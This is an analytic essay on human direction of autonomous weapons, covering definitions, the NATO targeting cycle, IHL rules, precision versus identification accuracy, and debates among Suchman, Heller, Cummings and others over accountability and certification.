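# Human direction of autonomous weapons as targeting becomes more precise

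## Autonomous weapons and the human decisions behind an attack

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some have been in service for decades. Warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without anyone pulling a trigger. Land mines also meet the definition because they go off when a person or vehicle disturbs them. The range of uses is now growing as armed forces invest in swarms, artificial intelligence (AI) for finding targets, and munitions that circle over an area until they find something to hit.

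Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns human direction, which means that accountable people set a weapon's purpose, its limits and the conditions for stopping. Knowing how armed forces arrive at an attack helps show what there is to direct, because firing comes late in a long series of decisions.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator, even if an operator can override it. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote this definition as the model of a "standard view" shared by many states, scholars and campaigning groups. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American categories rest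 mainly on the operator's role rather than on the technology's sophistication. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that causes it to treat something as a target. The profile describes a type of target, for instance through the infrared signature of a class of military vehicle. The user therefore does not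 choose, and probably will not know, which particular object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

People still choose the target profile, but that does not make the weapon less autonomous. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, where states discuss these weapons, stated in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) that a weapon still belongs to the category of autonomous weapons when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The hard questions are how much direction people give and when they give it. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its agreed definition adds that the weapon engages a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood object that this covers many weapons built only to hit objects, since falling debris can kill. It is not settled whether any of this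 will become binding law, and Anews reported that a conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years.

Some definitions are much stricter. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. As Lundgren and Wood complain, the declaration committed Britain to very little under such a strict definition. They also think the standard definition is too broad for most purposes, because it groups land mines with missile-armed drones. They would add further terms as needed, such as which functions the machine performs and whether it attacks people or objects. The broad definition is still useful for the question of who directs force, because it marks the point at which a person stops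 choosing individual targets.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends American warships. According to Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), in automatic mode it can search for a threat, detect it, evaluate it, track it, fire and check whether it has destroyed the target.

Unlike an autonomous weapon, a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper has a crew that watches its video from a ground station and decides what to attack and when to release a missile. The aircraft may steer itself along part of its route, but the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can navigate by itself or lock on to a target that someone has already picked.

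A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who formally decides on the attack. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, shows how the military began using such software. Drones were sending back far more video than anyone could watch. A single feed required at least three technicians, and analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. Maven's first task was to automate that work in the campaign against Islamic State. This early version labelled what the video contained, which is a modest form of decision support. Ekelhof treats software that suggests specific targets as a step beyond such labelling.

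### How an attack comes about

Ekelhof's article is a useful guide to the rest because it combines NATO's published doctrine with interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The doctrine has six phases. In practice they overlap and loop back, and other armed forces divide the work differently, but the decisions come in roughly the following order.

**Political objective.** Before the six phases begin, the North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member states, must decide that military intervention is necessary. It then sets the overall objectives, the desired end state and any restrictions, and approves target sets, which are broad classes such as air defences, supply depots or military leadership. Politicians therefore begin selecting targets before any officer has looked at a particular building. Ekelhof reports that their guidance is often very vague.

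**Commander's intent.** The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns that guidance into military objectives and then into tasks. The commander states what the force is to accomplish, under what circumstances and within what limits on civilian damage. Every later target should trace back to one of these objectives. US Air Force doctrine warns that when staff lose sight of them in the daily rush, the result is "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

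Intelligence staff do most of the work in target development. They study how the enemy's air defences or fuel supply function as a system and look for the points where an attack would matter, which can take months. Ekelhof gives the example of an oil refinery, where a bomb on the wrong part could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins the plant beyond repair, when a non-lethal method might have served the commander better. Staff then check that the intelligence is correct and current and that the target fits the objectives and the law. They also assess what would happen if they left the target alone. Legal and political advisers sit on the board that reviews the results. The commander approves, rejects or suspends each target, and the approved ones go on a prioritised list.

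Specialists match each target to a means of attack and estimate the harm it would do to civilians and their property. The commander weighs that estimate, gives final approval, and assigns the target to the air, land, sea or special operations forces, along with any restrictions.

In the strike stage, the unit plans its mission in detail and carries it out through a shorter cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on this stage, and people can easily assume that the important human judgement happens here too.

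The person who releases a weapon sometimes makes few of the decisions behind the attack. *Autonomous weapons*, a post by Ekelhof on the ICRC's law blog, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Headquarters staff have already vetted the compound. The pilot receives its description, its coordinates and a damage estimate, and carries bombs that steer themselves by satellite. Once the plane is within range, the computer suggests when to release the bombs and the pilot presses a switch, most likely without ever seeing the target. The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law. Although this routine mission has a human being in the cockpit, other people have decided nearly everything one would want a responsible person to decide, and they did so before take-off. Ekelhof chose a fixed target that planners had prepared well in advance,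 and she grants that a pilot's part can be very different when a target appears unexpectedly.

In the assessment stage, staff ask what the attack achieved. They can fairly easily establish whether a bomb hit an aircraft on a runway. If the purpose of bombing the airfield was to make a regime look incapable of protecting its people, success is harder to judge because it depends on public attitudes, which aerial photographs can't show. Learning how many civilians the attack harmed can also require an inspection on the ground. The commander uses the findings to adjust the objectives, and the process starts again.

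### Where machines take over

Autonomy can be introduced at one stage of this process without changing the others. When Ekelhof wrote, American forces already had one program for estimating how effective a weapon would be against a target and another for estimating collateral damage. Both are used in choosing a weapon, while Maven is used in target development. No military software in 2018 could analyse a whole enemy system and recommend how to attack it, which requires some understanding of the commander's aims, but Ekelhof expected demand for such software soon. By December 2025, the ICRC was listing the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends.

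The Phalanx automates nearly all of the strike but none of the steps before it. Ekelhof leaves such weapons out of her analysis because a ship under missile attack has no time for target boards. People still make decisions in advance when they program the kinds of threat it may engage and switch it on. A munition that searches for radars over enemy territory would fit the full targeting process better. The council would still approve air defences as a target set, the commander would still decide whether they mattered that week, and planners would still have to pick the area and the hours. The weapon would then find the radars and fire on them.

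Which functions a machine performs matters as well as how many. Lundgren and Wood point out that a machine that tracks a target identified by a person raises fewer worries than one that finds a target for a person to track. In the second case, a person is involved throughout, but the machine has chosen the target. Ekelhof similarly argues that intelligence software may have just as much influence on who gets attacked as automated weapon release, the step that most worries political and military leaders. Such software can filter what analysts see or affect which targets reach the approved list. A decision-support system can change the outcome of most decisions even when a person formally makes all of them.

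### In, on and out of the loop

Commentators usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. The Reaper is an example.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Crews usually operate ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx this way.
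- With a human **out of the loop**, nobody supervises the weapon or can step in between activation and strike. A buried mine works like this.

An autonomous weapon, as defined above, can operate with a person supervising it ("on the loop") or without one ("out of the loop"). The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines a major exception.

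The US Department of Defense instead classifies systems as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous, which correspond roughly to the three positions. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision of the directive, corrected the common belief that the policy required a human in the loop. It had no such requirement, and the phrase appeared nowhere in it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that people routinely confuse the department's terms as well.

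The loop terms are confusing and, more seriously, describe only the last stage of an attack. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot is in the loop by any reading, because no bomb falls until the pilot presses the switch. The campaign group Article 36 holds that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without awareness of what one is doing, is not human control in any substantive sense. One can reply that the pilot attacks a known target on the word of people who examined it carefully. Ekelhof thinks both sides are wrong to focus on the pilot, because many people share control across the whole process. She would ask whether the organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. That seems right about the F-16, but sharing control so widely also makes the problem harder, because each person may assume that somebody else did the thinking.

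### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules that bear on every attack.

**Distinction** means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers also may not target fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

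Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Commanders must not attack if the civilian harm they expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

**Precautions** are the steps that planners and commanders must take, where feasible, to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon or time of attack that reduces the danger, and giving warning.

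In the process Ekelhof describes, staff apply these rules at several stages. Lawyers check distinction when targets go on the list, the commander judges proportionality using the damage estimate, and the unit takes further precautions just before the strike. An autonomous weapon removes the last of these checks, unless someone is supervising it closely enough to intervene. The ICRC concludes that users must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike when they activate the weapon, for the whole area and time in which it is active.

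Predicting whether a target will still be a military objective when an autonomous weapon strikes is harder for some targets than others. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in six hours. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC contrasts it with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same to a sensor both times. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and forbid their use against people altogether.

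The ICRC's reasoning depends on a disputed point about when an attack begins. If a weapon strikes ten times after one activation, the ICRC counts ten attacks, all of which begin at activation. It holds this partly because only people can make the legal assessment and activation is their last chance to do so. This argument starts from the conclusion that a person must be the judge, and the ICRC acknowledges that views diverge. But if an attack began only when the weapon found its target, the legal duties would fall due when there might be nobody present to perform them.

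Suppose a munition searching for air-defence radars never mistook anything else for one. It would find and fix its target better than any pilot and would remove a large class of terrible errors, but people would still have to direct the attack. The council would have to decide whether to go to war, and the commander whether air defences were worth attacking. Someone would have to ask who lives beside the radar, and whether to carry on once the enemy offered to talk. Software already helps with some of the work behind these decisions and may come to help with more.

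## What precision measures and what it leaves undecided

When officials call a weapon precise, they usually mean delivery precision, which is how close it lands to the point where someone aimed it. The imaginary munition that never misidentified anything else as a radar has identification accuracy, which is how often the thing attacked is what the attacker took it to be. A weapon can have either without the other, and even a weapon with both can carry out an attack that nobody should have ordered.

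The American attempts to kill Iraq's leaders in 2003 show that precise delivery achieves little by itself. Amos Fox recounts in the *RUSI Journal* (2024) that American bombs hit Dora Farms, where intelligence suggested that Saddam Hussein might be hiding, but he was not there. A few weeks later, two satellite-guided bombs hit the home of his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, who was there and survived. In March and April, American forces tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders and killed none of them, and more than 100 bystanders died in the attempts.

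### How close a round lands

Engineers usually measure delivery precision by the circular error probable (CEP). The Department of Defense defines it as the radius of the circle in which half of a missile's projectiles should fall, so a smaller CEP means a tighter spread.

A short formula gives the chance of landing within any other distance. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, a tutorial from the US Naval Postgraduate School, assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the target and equally wide in every direction. If σ is the standard deviation of that curve, a round lands within a distance r with probability 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²). Setting this to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ, and substituting that back gives:

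P(within r) = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Suppose a bomb has a CEP of 5 metres. For r = 10 metres, r/CEP is 2 and its square is 4, so the chance of the bomb landing within that distance of the aim point is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. The chance of it landing within 15 metres is 99.8 percent.

Washburn warns that analysts also use the formula where it is at best approximate, for instance when rounds scatter much more along the line of fire than across it. A more serious problem is bias, an error common to every shot, which can come from misaligned equipment or a mistake about where the target is. The shots then land in a tight group in the wrong place. The CEP may not reveal this, because *Examination of Circular Error Probable Approximation Techniques* allows the circle to be centred on either the target or the average point of impact. A tester who uses the average point of impact will record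 a very small CEP for a weapon that consistently lands 30 metres to the left of the target. Similarly, if an analyst enters the coordinates of the house next door, the 94 percent applies to that house and not to the intended target.

The same formula helps explain why precise weapons might spare bystanders. If a bomb destroys its target whenever it lands within some lethal radius, substituting that radius for r gives the chance of success. That chance depends only on the ratio of lethal radius to CEP, so an attacker who halves the CEP can use a bomb with half the lethal radius, which covers a quarter of the area, and be just as likely to destroy the target. This can spare bystanders if the attacker chooses the smaller bomb and they are outside its reach. During the withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021, American forces struck a car that they believed was carrying enemy fighters. Fox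 calls the strike accurate because it hit the car and killed the people inside, but it also killed others nearby, including seven children.

### How often the weapon finds the right thing

Software that looks for targets can miss some and flag things that are not targets. The share of its flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare the targets are.

Take an invented example in which 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are missile launchers. The classifier finds 95 percent of the launchers, which is 19. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 980 vehicles, which is about 10. It therefore flags about 29 vehicles, and about a third of them are not launchers. Yet it has judged almost 99 percent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, and its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. (Software that never flagged anything would score 98 percent.)

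The table changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are illustrations.

| Vehicles in the area | Launchers among them | Rate of false flags | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 1% | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 19 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% | 1.9 | 10.0 | 84% |
| 100 | 20 | 1% | 19 | 0.8 | 4% |

If engineers cut the rate of false flags to 0.1 percent, only about one flag in twenty is wrong. If a commander moves the original classifier to a district with just two launchers, most of its flags are wrong. The last row matters most for human direction. A commander who confines the original classifier to a launch site, where 20 of 100 vehicles are launchers, improves accuracy slightly more than the engineers did by cutting the rate of false flags tenfold. People choose the area before launch, along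 with other mission parameters, and here that choice affects accuracy as much as the engineering does.

A person using a decision-support system can recheck the 29 flagged vehicles before anyone attacks. An autonomous weapon using the same classifier to match its target profile would attack them until it ran out of munitions.

Real classifiers rarely come with error rates as firm as these. Lucy Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* quotes Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman who led a Pentagon advisory board, on why machine learning had trouble with terrorism. He said in 2017 that the algorithms needed enormous amounts of training data and that "terrorism is very rare". Schmidt was talking about training, but rarity also leads to false alarms, because nearly everything the software sees in the field is something other than terrorism.

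Performance also changes from place to place. Project Maven's developers trained its software on thousands of hours of old drone video from the Middle East. According to Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, differences in the trial area caused problems, and the team had to revise the software. An error rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the error rate in another, and an enemy has good reason to make the setting unfamiliar.

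### Who decides what counts as a target

In the launcher example, somebody must already know which vehicles are launchers. For a test, people label the right answers beforehand, and the software scores well if it agrees with them. Relying on their labels is fairly safe when the label is "launcher" but much less safe when it is "militant".

Suchman, a professor emerita at Lancaster University, builds her critique on this difference. She argues that people who claim accuracy for weapons systematically confuse hitting a designated target with establishing that the target is legitimate. Making a weapon hit more reliably cannot settle who is a legitimate target. Her main example is American counterterrorism, where the people under attack wore no uniforms. She says that American forces fell back largely on ethnic and behavioural profiling, and could treat someone as a threat merely for being associated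 with a category of suspects.

Suchman also recalls a distinction from the 1980s argument over missile defence. Engineers can verify that a system meets its specification, but passing every test does not show that the specification suits the world in which the system will operate. To make Maven's first training set, people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories. Suchman asks what those categories were, and what exactly made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck".

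Signature strikes show how such labels can be wrong. American forces targeted people because of a pattern in their behaviour or circumstances, without necessarily knowing who they were. Responsible Statecraft reports that people in Pakistan and Yemen were sometimes targeted because they were men of military age who lived in a particular town. It also reports that the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found in 2015 that the practice confused civilian and combatant conduct in certain cultures. Software trained on the records of those campaigns could repeat the confusion and still get an excellent score, if its testers used the same labels. Laurie Blank of Emory University calls the result "temporal accountability collapse", because the mistake that kills someone may date from training, years before the strike.

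Better images don't necessarily prevent mistaken killings. In 2010 American forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan, after air crews, analysts and ground troops had worked to achieve "positive identification" of a threat. Suchman cites the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who doubts that sharper images would prevent such mistakes when viewers already feel that the people on screen are dangerous.

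To show the scale of the problem, Suchman cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of the 3,341 people killed, the Bureau lists 190 as children, 534 as civilians and 52 as high-profile targets. The remaining 2,565, about 77 percent, appear only as "other". The share of civilians among the dead could be as low as 22 percent, if all the "others" were fighters, or as high as 98 percent, if none were. Neither extreme is credible, but too much information is missing to calculate how accurately targets were identified. In 2012 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, suggested that no earlier weapon had allowed the United States to distinguish more effectively between an al-Qaeda terrorist and innocent civilians, a claim these figures can neither confirm nor refute.

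Suchman goes further than this evidence allows when she concludes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" such operations. The Pakistan figures end two years before Maven began. They reflect the mistakes of people who worked with drone video and telephone records, and good software might have caught some of those mistakes. Her argument about categories is also weaker when the target is a tank or a missile launcher, the kind of object to which the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons, and strongest when the weapon looks for people.

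The duty of distinction falls on people. Article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes, places it on "the Parties to the conflict". A state cannot meet that duty by showing that its missile landed within 5 metres of the person it intended to hit.

### When volume outweighs accuracy

Even if the categories are sound and errors are rare, the total harm still depends on how many strikes a force carries out. To use illustrative numbers again, 100 strikes with an error rate of 10 percent would hit the wrong thing 10 times, while 1,000 strikes with an error rate of 2 percent would do so 20 times. The lower error rate results in fewer wrong strikes only if the force carries out fewer than 500 strikes.

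According to an unsigned summary of a talk by Mitt Regan, a professor who works on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, confidence in AI's accuracy can lead to more strikes and so to greater cumulative harm to civilians. Regan calls this a "paradox of precision". The arithmetic shows that this outcome is possible, but only evidence about how commanders and governments behave could show that it occurs, and the summary contains none.

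Anderson (2011), in *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum*, supposes that drones lower civilian casualties, as the CIA's director had claimed, and then considers the objection that this weakens a government's reasons not to use force at all. Jus in bello governs conduct within a war, and jus ad bellum governs the decision to resort to one. A weapon could improve a state's record under jus in bello while making the state more willing to use force.

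In his contribution to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Ethics, Technology & War*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that drones are so easy to use, and carry so little military or political risk, that governments are tempted to use them more and to relax the restrictions on their use. He believes the Obama administration did relax them, without public debate. If he is right, the calculation above is too optimistic, because it assumes that the error rate stays at 2 percent as the number of strikes grows.

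The evidence for all this is suggestive at best. Suchman, again citing the Bureau, reports that American counterterrorism air strikes doubled after President Trump took office in 2017, the year his administration exempted parts of Somalia and Yemen from Obama's rules for preventing civilian casualties. This shows that policy can quickly change the number of strikes, but it hardly supports Regan's mechanism, since the missiles had not suddenly become more accurate. Jon Lindsay's account of his time with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province comes closer to supporting it. According to Suchman's summary, the task force was mandated to produce targets and favoured raids and other direct action, and it kept producing targets at the expense of understanding the people around it. Such an organisation would probably attack more if targets came faster. Targeting is certainly getting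 faster. The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of their campaign in Iran, more than in the first six months of bombing against Islamic State, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*.

Fox describes a different "Precision Paradox", in which a strike hits its target but fails to achieve its purpose, so the attacker strikes again, and civilian casualties mount with each repetition. This can happen without overconfidence. He notes that guided munitions made up roughly 8 percent of those used in the 1991 Gulf War, 29 percent in Kosovo, 60 percent in the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan and 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Yet the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, where the Americans used precision weapons heavily, lasted nearly ten months, about as long as Verdun.

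The comparison with Verdun proves little, because a city full of determined defenders is slow to take with any weapon. Fox admits that nobody can rerun the battle of Mosul with unguided bombs, so he calls his paradox a heuristic rather than a law. He should have applied the same caution to his claim that guided and unguided campaigns cause comparable destruction.

### Precision as a moral credential

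Maja Zehfuss, a scholar of international politics, objects to how the word "precision" helps the governments that use it. Her 2018 book *War and the Politics of Ethics* examines Western wars since the end of the Cold War, whose defenders presented them as ethical. She treats precision bombing as one of the practices meant to make these wars ethical, along with teaching soldiers ethics and studying the local culture. According to Michael Neu's 2019 review, she argues that this commitment to ethics made the wars easier to wage and their violence harder for the West to see.

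She points out that assessments of collateral damage cover only the immediate damage at the point of impact. She also argues that those who praise precision bombing fail to account properly for the killing they call accidental. In her view, anyone estimating how many people a bomb will kill has already skipped the questions of how the decision to bomb came about, what the killing is meant to achieve and what else might be done. Without those questions, she says, one is left with "a disembodied calculation".

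Her suspicion has some historical support. The political scientists Stacie Goddard and Colleen Larkin argue that American air forces' commitment to precision bombing strengthened the public norm of sparing civilians, rather than resulting from it. If they are right, the habit of judging air power by its precision comes in good part from people who were already promoting it.

Neu admires the book but thinks it concedes too much. He objects that Zehfuss concentrates on killing, when war also maims, displaces and starves people, and that she accepts too readily that Western governments face a true dilemma between bombing and standing by. Zehfuss may also claim too much when she writes that the commitment to ethics has produced "ever more overwhelming, intrusive, and deadly violence". If "deadly" refers to numbers of dead, she would need to show that these wars killed more people than earlier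 ones, which would be hard given the area bombing of the Second World War. Her point about the missing questions does not depend on that claim.

### Do precise weapons reduce civilian harm?

Defenders of precise weapons reply that critics neglect the alternative, since a force that gives up guided bombs may use unguided ones instead. According to a Hoover Institution essay, better intelligence and greater precision "should lead to less loss of civilian life". David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, extends the argument to autonomous weapons in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He thinks that most proposed restrictions are well intentioned but ill informed, and that they would probably put more lives at risk. He assumes that experienced operators who know the law will use the weapons.

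The defenders have a strong case on harm per strike. For the same target and the same chance of destroying it, a smaller CEP permits a smaller explosion, which very likely often saves lives. Even Fox grants that the claims for precision hold up better in counterterrorism than in conventional war. But Hoover's "should" is a prediction. Testing it would require the number of strikes, the targets, the weapons and the civilian deaths for comparable attacks with and without guidance. Fox says that most such data on states' precision strikes is secret or was never collected.

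The most useful evidence comes from Saudi and Emirati air strikes, which changed with the supervision the two air forces were under. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* reports that in Yemen they targeted civilians less for a time after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi drew attention to their conduct, then more again when United Nations monitoring weakened. In Syria, where they flew against Islamic State using American intelligence and under American targeting rules and operational control, their strikes kept more narrowly to military targets. The two wars differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the American rules achieved. The changes within Yemen are stronger evidence, because the bombs were still accurate after the monitoring weakened, and that accuracy helped the people in charge hit civilians when they wanted to.

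## Why precise weapons may still need purposes set by people

The Saudi and Emirati air strikes in Yemen illustrate a general argument that people must set a weapon's purpose however precise it becomes. The argument has four premises:

1. Precision relates an effect to an aim, so a precise weapon needs an aim from somewhere else.
2. Whom to fight, how much harm an advantage justifies and when to stop are value judgements, and no sensor reading settles them.
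3. Accountable people must make those judgements.
4. The law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, so restraint depends on someone who is free to refrain.

If all four premises hold, even a perfect weapon would need human direction. But someone could accept that a weapon needs an aim and that aims involve values, and still want a machine to do the judging, so each premise needs its own defence.

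### Precision needs an aim

Nobody can test a weapon's delivery precision until somebody has picked an aim point, or its identification accuracy until somebody has defined the categories. The premise is therefore close to true by definition, and the obvious objection is that it requires very little human direction. A single order from a distant commander, given long before the strike, might supply all the aim a weapon needs.

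In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that these weapons carry out rules people wrote for them and don't decide anything themselves. Such a rule might tell the weapon to fire if a camera image matches one in its database with a probability above 95 percent, and otherwise to keep searching. On this view, when the weapon kills, the decision to kill was made by whoever chose the kinds of people and objects it would attack.

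The ICRC suggested in 2018 that this is not enough, because a commander who doesn't know which vehicle the weapon will strike arguably isn't applying any intent to that particular attack. Heller replies that armed forces have fought this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine within range once a helicopter has fired it at a sonar contact. CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine, could tell Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and launched a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came close enough. Infantry sometimes shoot at a place where they only suspect the enemy is hiding, to make him move or fire back.

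Heller is right that a general order can carry human intent. But in his examples, soldiers who fire on a suspected position are there to see what happens and can stop, whereas a mine stays where its crew left it. If the Cold War had led to open fighting and then ended in an armistice, a CAPTOR mine would still have fired on a target the next day unless someone had switched it off. People would have set its purpose, but their reasons for doing so would no longer have applied. This is a good argument for time limits and a way of recalling the weapon, but it doesn't show that anyone must approve each shot.

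### Values that sensors can't measure

Even if sensors could count everyone in a building and software could predict exactly who would die in an attack on it, the commander would still have to decide whether those deaths were excessive. Heller takes an example from the legal scholar Jeroen van den Boogaard, in which the choice is between sparing vital civilian infrastructure and destroying one tank with four soldiers in it. There is no common unit for measuring the value of each. The philosopher Peter Asaro adds that people partly settle what such things are worth as they weigh them. If so, a machine has no fixed answer to look up.

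Machines might still learn to make these judgements. Elliot Winter, another legal scholar, proposes comparing the number of civilians an attack would kill with the number of people its military gain would save, which software could calculate. Engineers could also train a system to reproduce the decisions of experienced commanders.

Heller doubts that Winter's unit always works, but he doubts just as much that soldiers do better. Many military lawyers have questioned whether people can apply such an ambiguous test. A cruise missile may fly for 15 minutes after its crew has made the judgement, and civilians can arrive at the target in that time. He also thinks some cases are easy for anyone to judge. An attack on a submarine endangers few or no civilians, and if the target were someone like Osama bin Laden, only massive harm to bystanders would be excessive.

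In the bin Laden example, somebody has already decided that his death is worth a great deal. Winter's sum depends on a similar, unstated decision. Suppose an attack would kill 12 civilians and save 10 of the attacker's own soldiers, and the rule is that an attack must save more lives than it takes. The attack fails if every life counts the same but passes if a soldier counts double, even though the sensor data are identical. A system trained on past commanders' decisions would copy whatever weights they gave to soldiers' and civilians' lives.

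The premise holds, but it doesn't show that a machine could never judge well. If some answers about civilian harm are better than others, a capable enough machine might find the better ones more often than an exhausted officer would.

Distinction is easier to delegate to machines than proportionality, because much of it depends on outward signs. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. Civilians lose their protection through acts such as firing at troops or carrying ammunition to the front line, and their motives rarely matter. Human Rights Watch describes a harder case, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller replies that if the guns are recognisably toys, the problem is recognising objects, and he mentions a commercial detector that identifies certain weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty. (Such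 a figure can mean very little where real guns are rare, as the missile-launcher example showed.) He concedes that a human would understand the scene better if the toys look real and the mother shouts nothing clear.

### Who should answer for the judgement

Unlike a person, a weapon cannot stand trial, accept punishment or explain itself to those it has harmed. Human Rights Watch therefore warns of "accountability gaps", in which an autonomous weapon carries out an act that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, but no person is criminally liable.

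Heller believes the gap is much smaller than critics think. A commander who uses such a weapon to murder civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle, and the order will probably leave a trace in the machine. He accepts that programmers, officers and procurement officials may each try to pass the blame. But once commanders know of one such crime, they can hardly plead ignorance after the next. He thinks the gap should be compared with the one that already exists when human soldiers do the killing. That seems the right comparison, particularly since so many wrongful deaths are mistakes. Gregory McNeal, whom Heller cites, estimates that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

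That figure also supports a more serious objection. If people err more than machines, insisting on people will cost lives.

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a friendly-fire accident in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). On 14 April 1994, American F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurds in northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel. Someone on the radar plane supporting the patrol had given them permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

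An autonomous weapon might have been better at telling a Black Hawk from a Hind. But it might still have killed the same 26 people if its instructions had been to attack any helicopter that lacked clearance, because the radar plane's crew never passed on word that the helicopters were cleared.

Heller bases his general argument on psychology. He returns to the soldier facing the children with toy guns, but imagines him as a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and is terrified of dying. He says critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a calm, rational person who doesn't exist in combat. He also doesn't expect much from a human supervisor, since operators tend to trust the machine too much or too little. He would rather have people make their decisions before the fighting starts, when they have time to think.

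He takes this proposal from Cummings, who calls it "meaningful human certification". First, a senior decision maker certifies that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Then the armed forces and the manufacturer must show that the weapon can find and attack that target with better odds than a human. Cummings thinks Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet this standard against well-mapped buildings and bridges. In 2019 she thought no system that relied on machine learning met it against moving targets, and she gave the example of vision software that struggled with a school bus lying on its side. If a weapon ever did meet the standard against moving targets, she believes armed forces would be obliged to use it.

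Certification moves human judgement to an earlier stage, where it can still go badly wrong. In May 1999 an American plane dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the error. Cummings, writing in Technology and Society, gives this example alongside the helicopters and comments that at least the line of accountability was clear. Yet planners usually have days or weeks to prepare for such targets and are not under fire.

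Her scheme also depends on tests that she admits nobody knew how to run, because engineers could not predict when a vision system would misidentify something. She would make manufacturers share the burden of proof, and would end the American practice of indemnifying them against battlefield accidents.

Heller complains that critics idealise soldiers, but his own comparison is also lopsided because he compares real soldiers with the weapons he expects in the future. He calls it highly likely that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than people do, but he doesn't claim that they do so now. His objection succeeds against anyone who assumes that a person at the trigger makes civilians safer. Accountable people are still needed, however, because certifying a weapon is itself a judgement for which somebody must answer.

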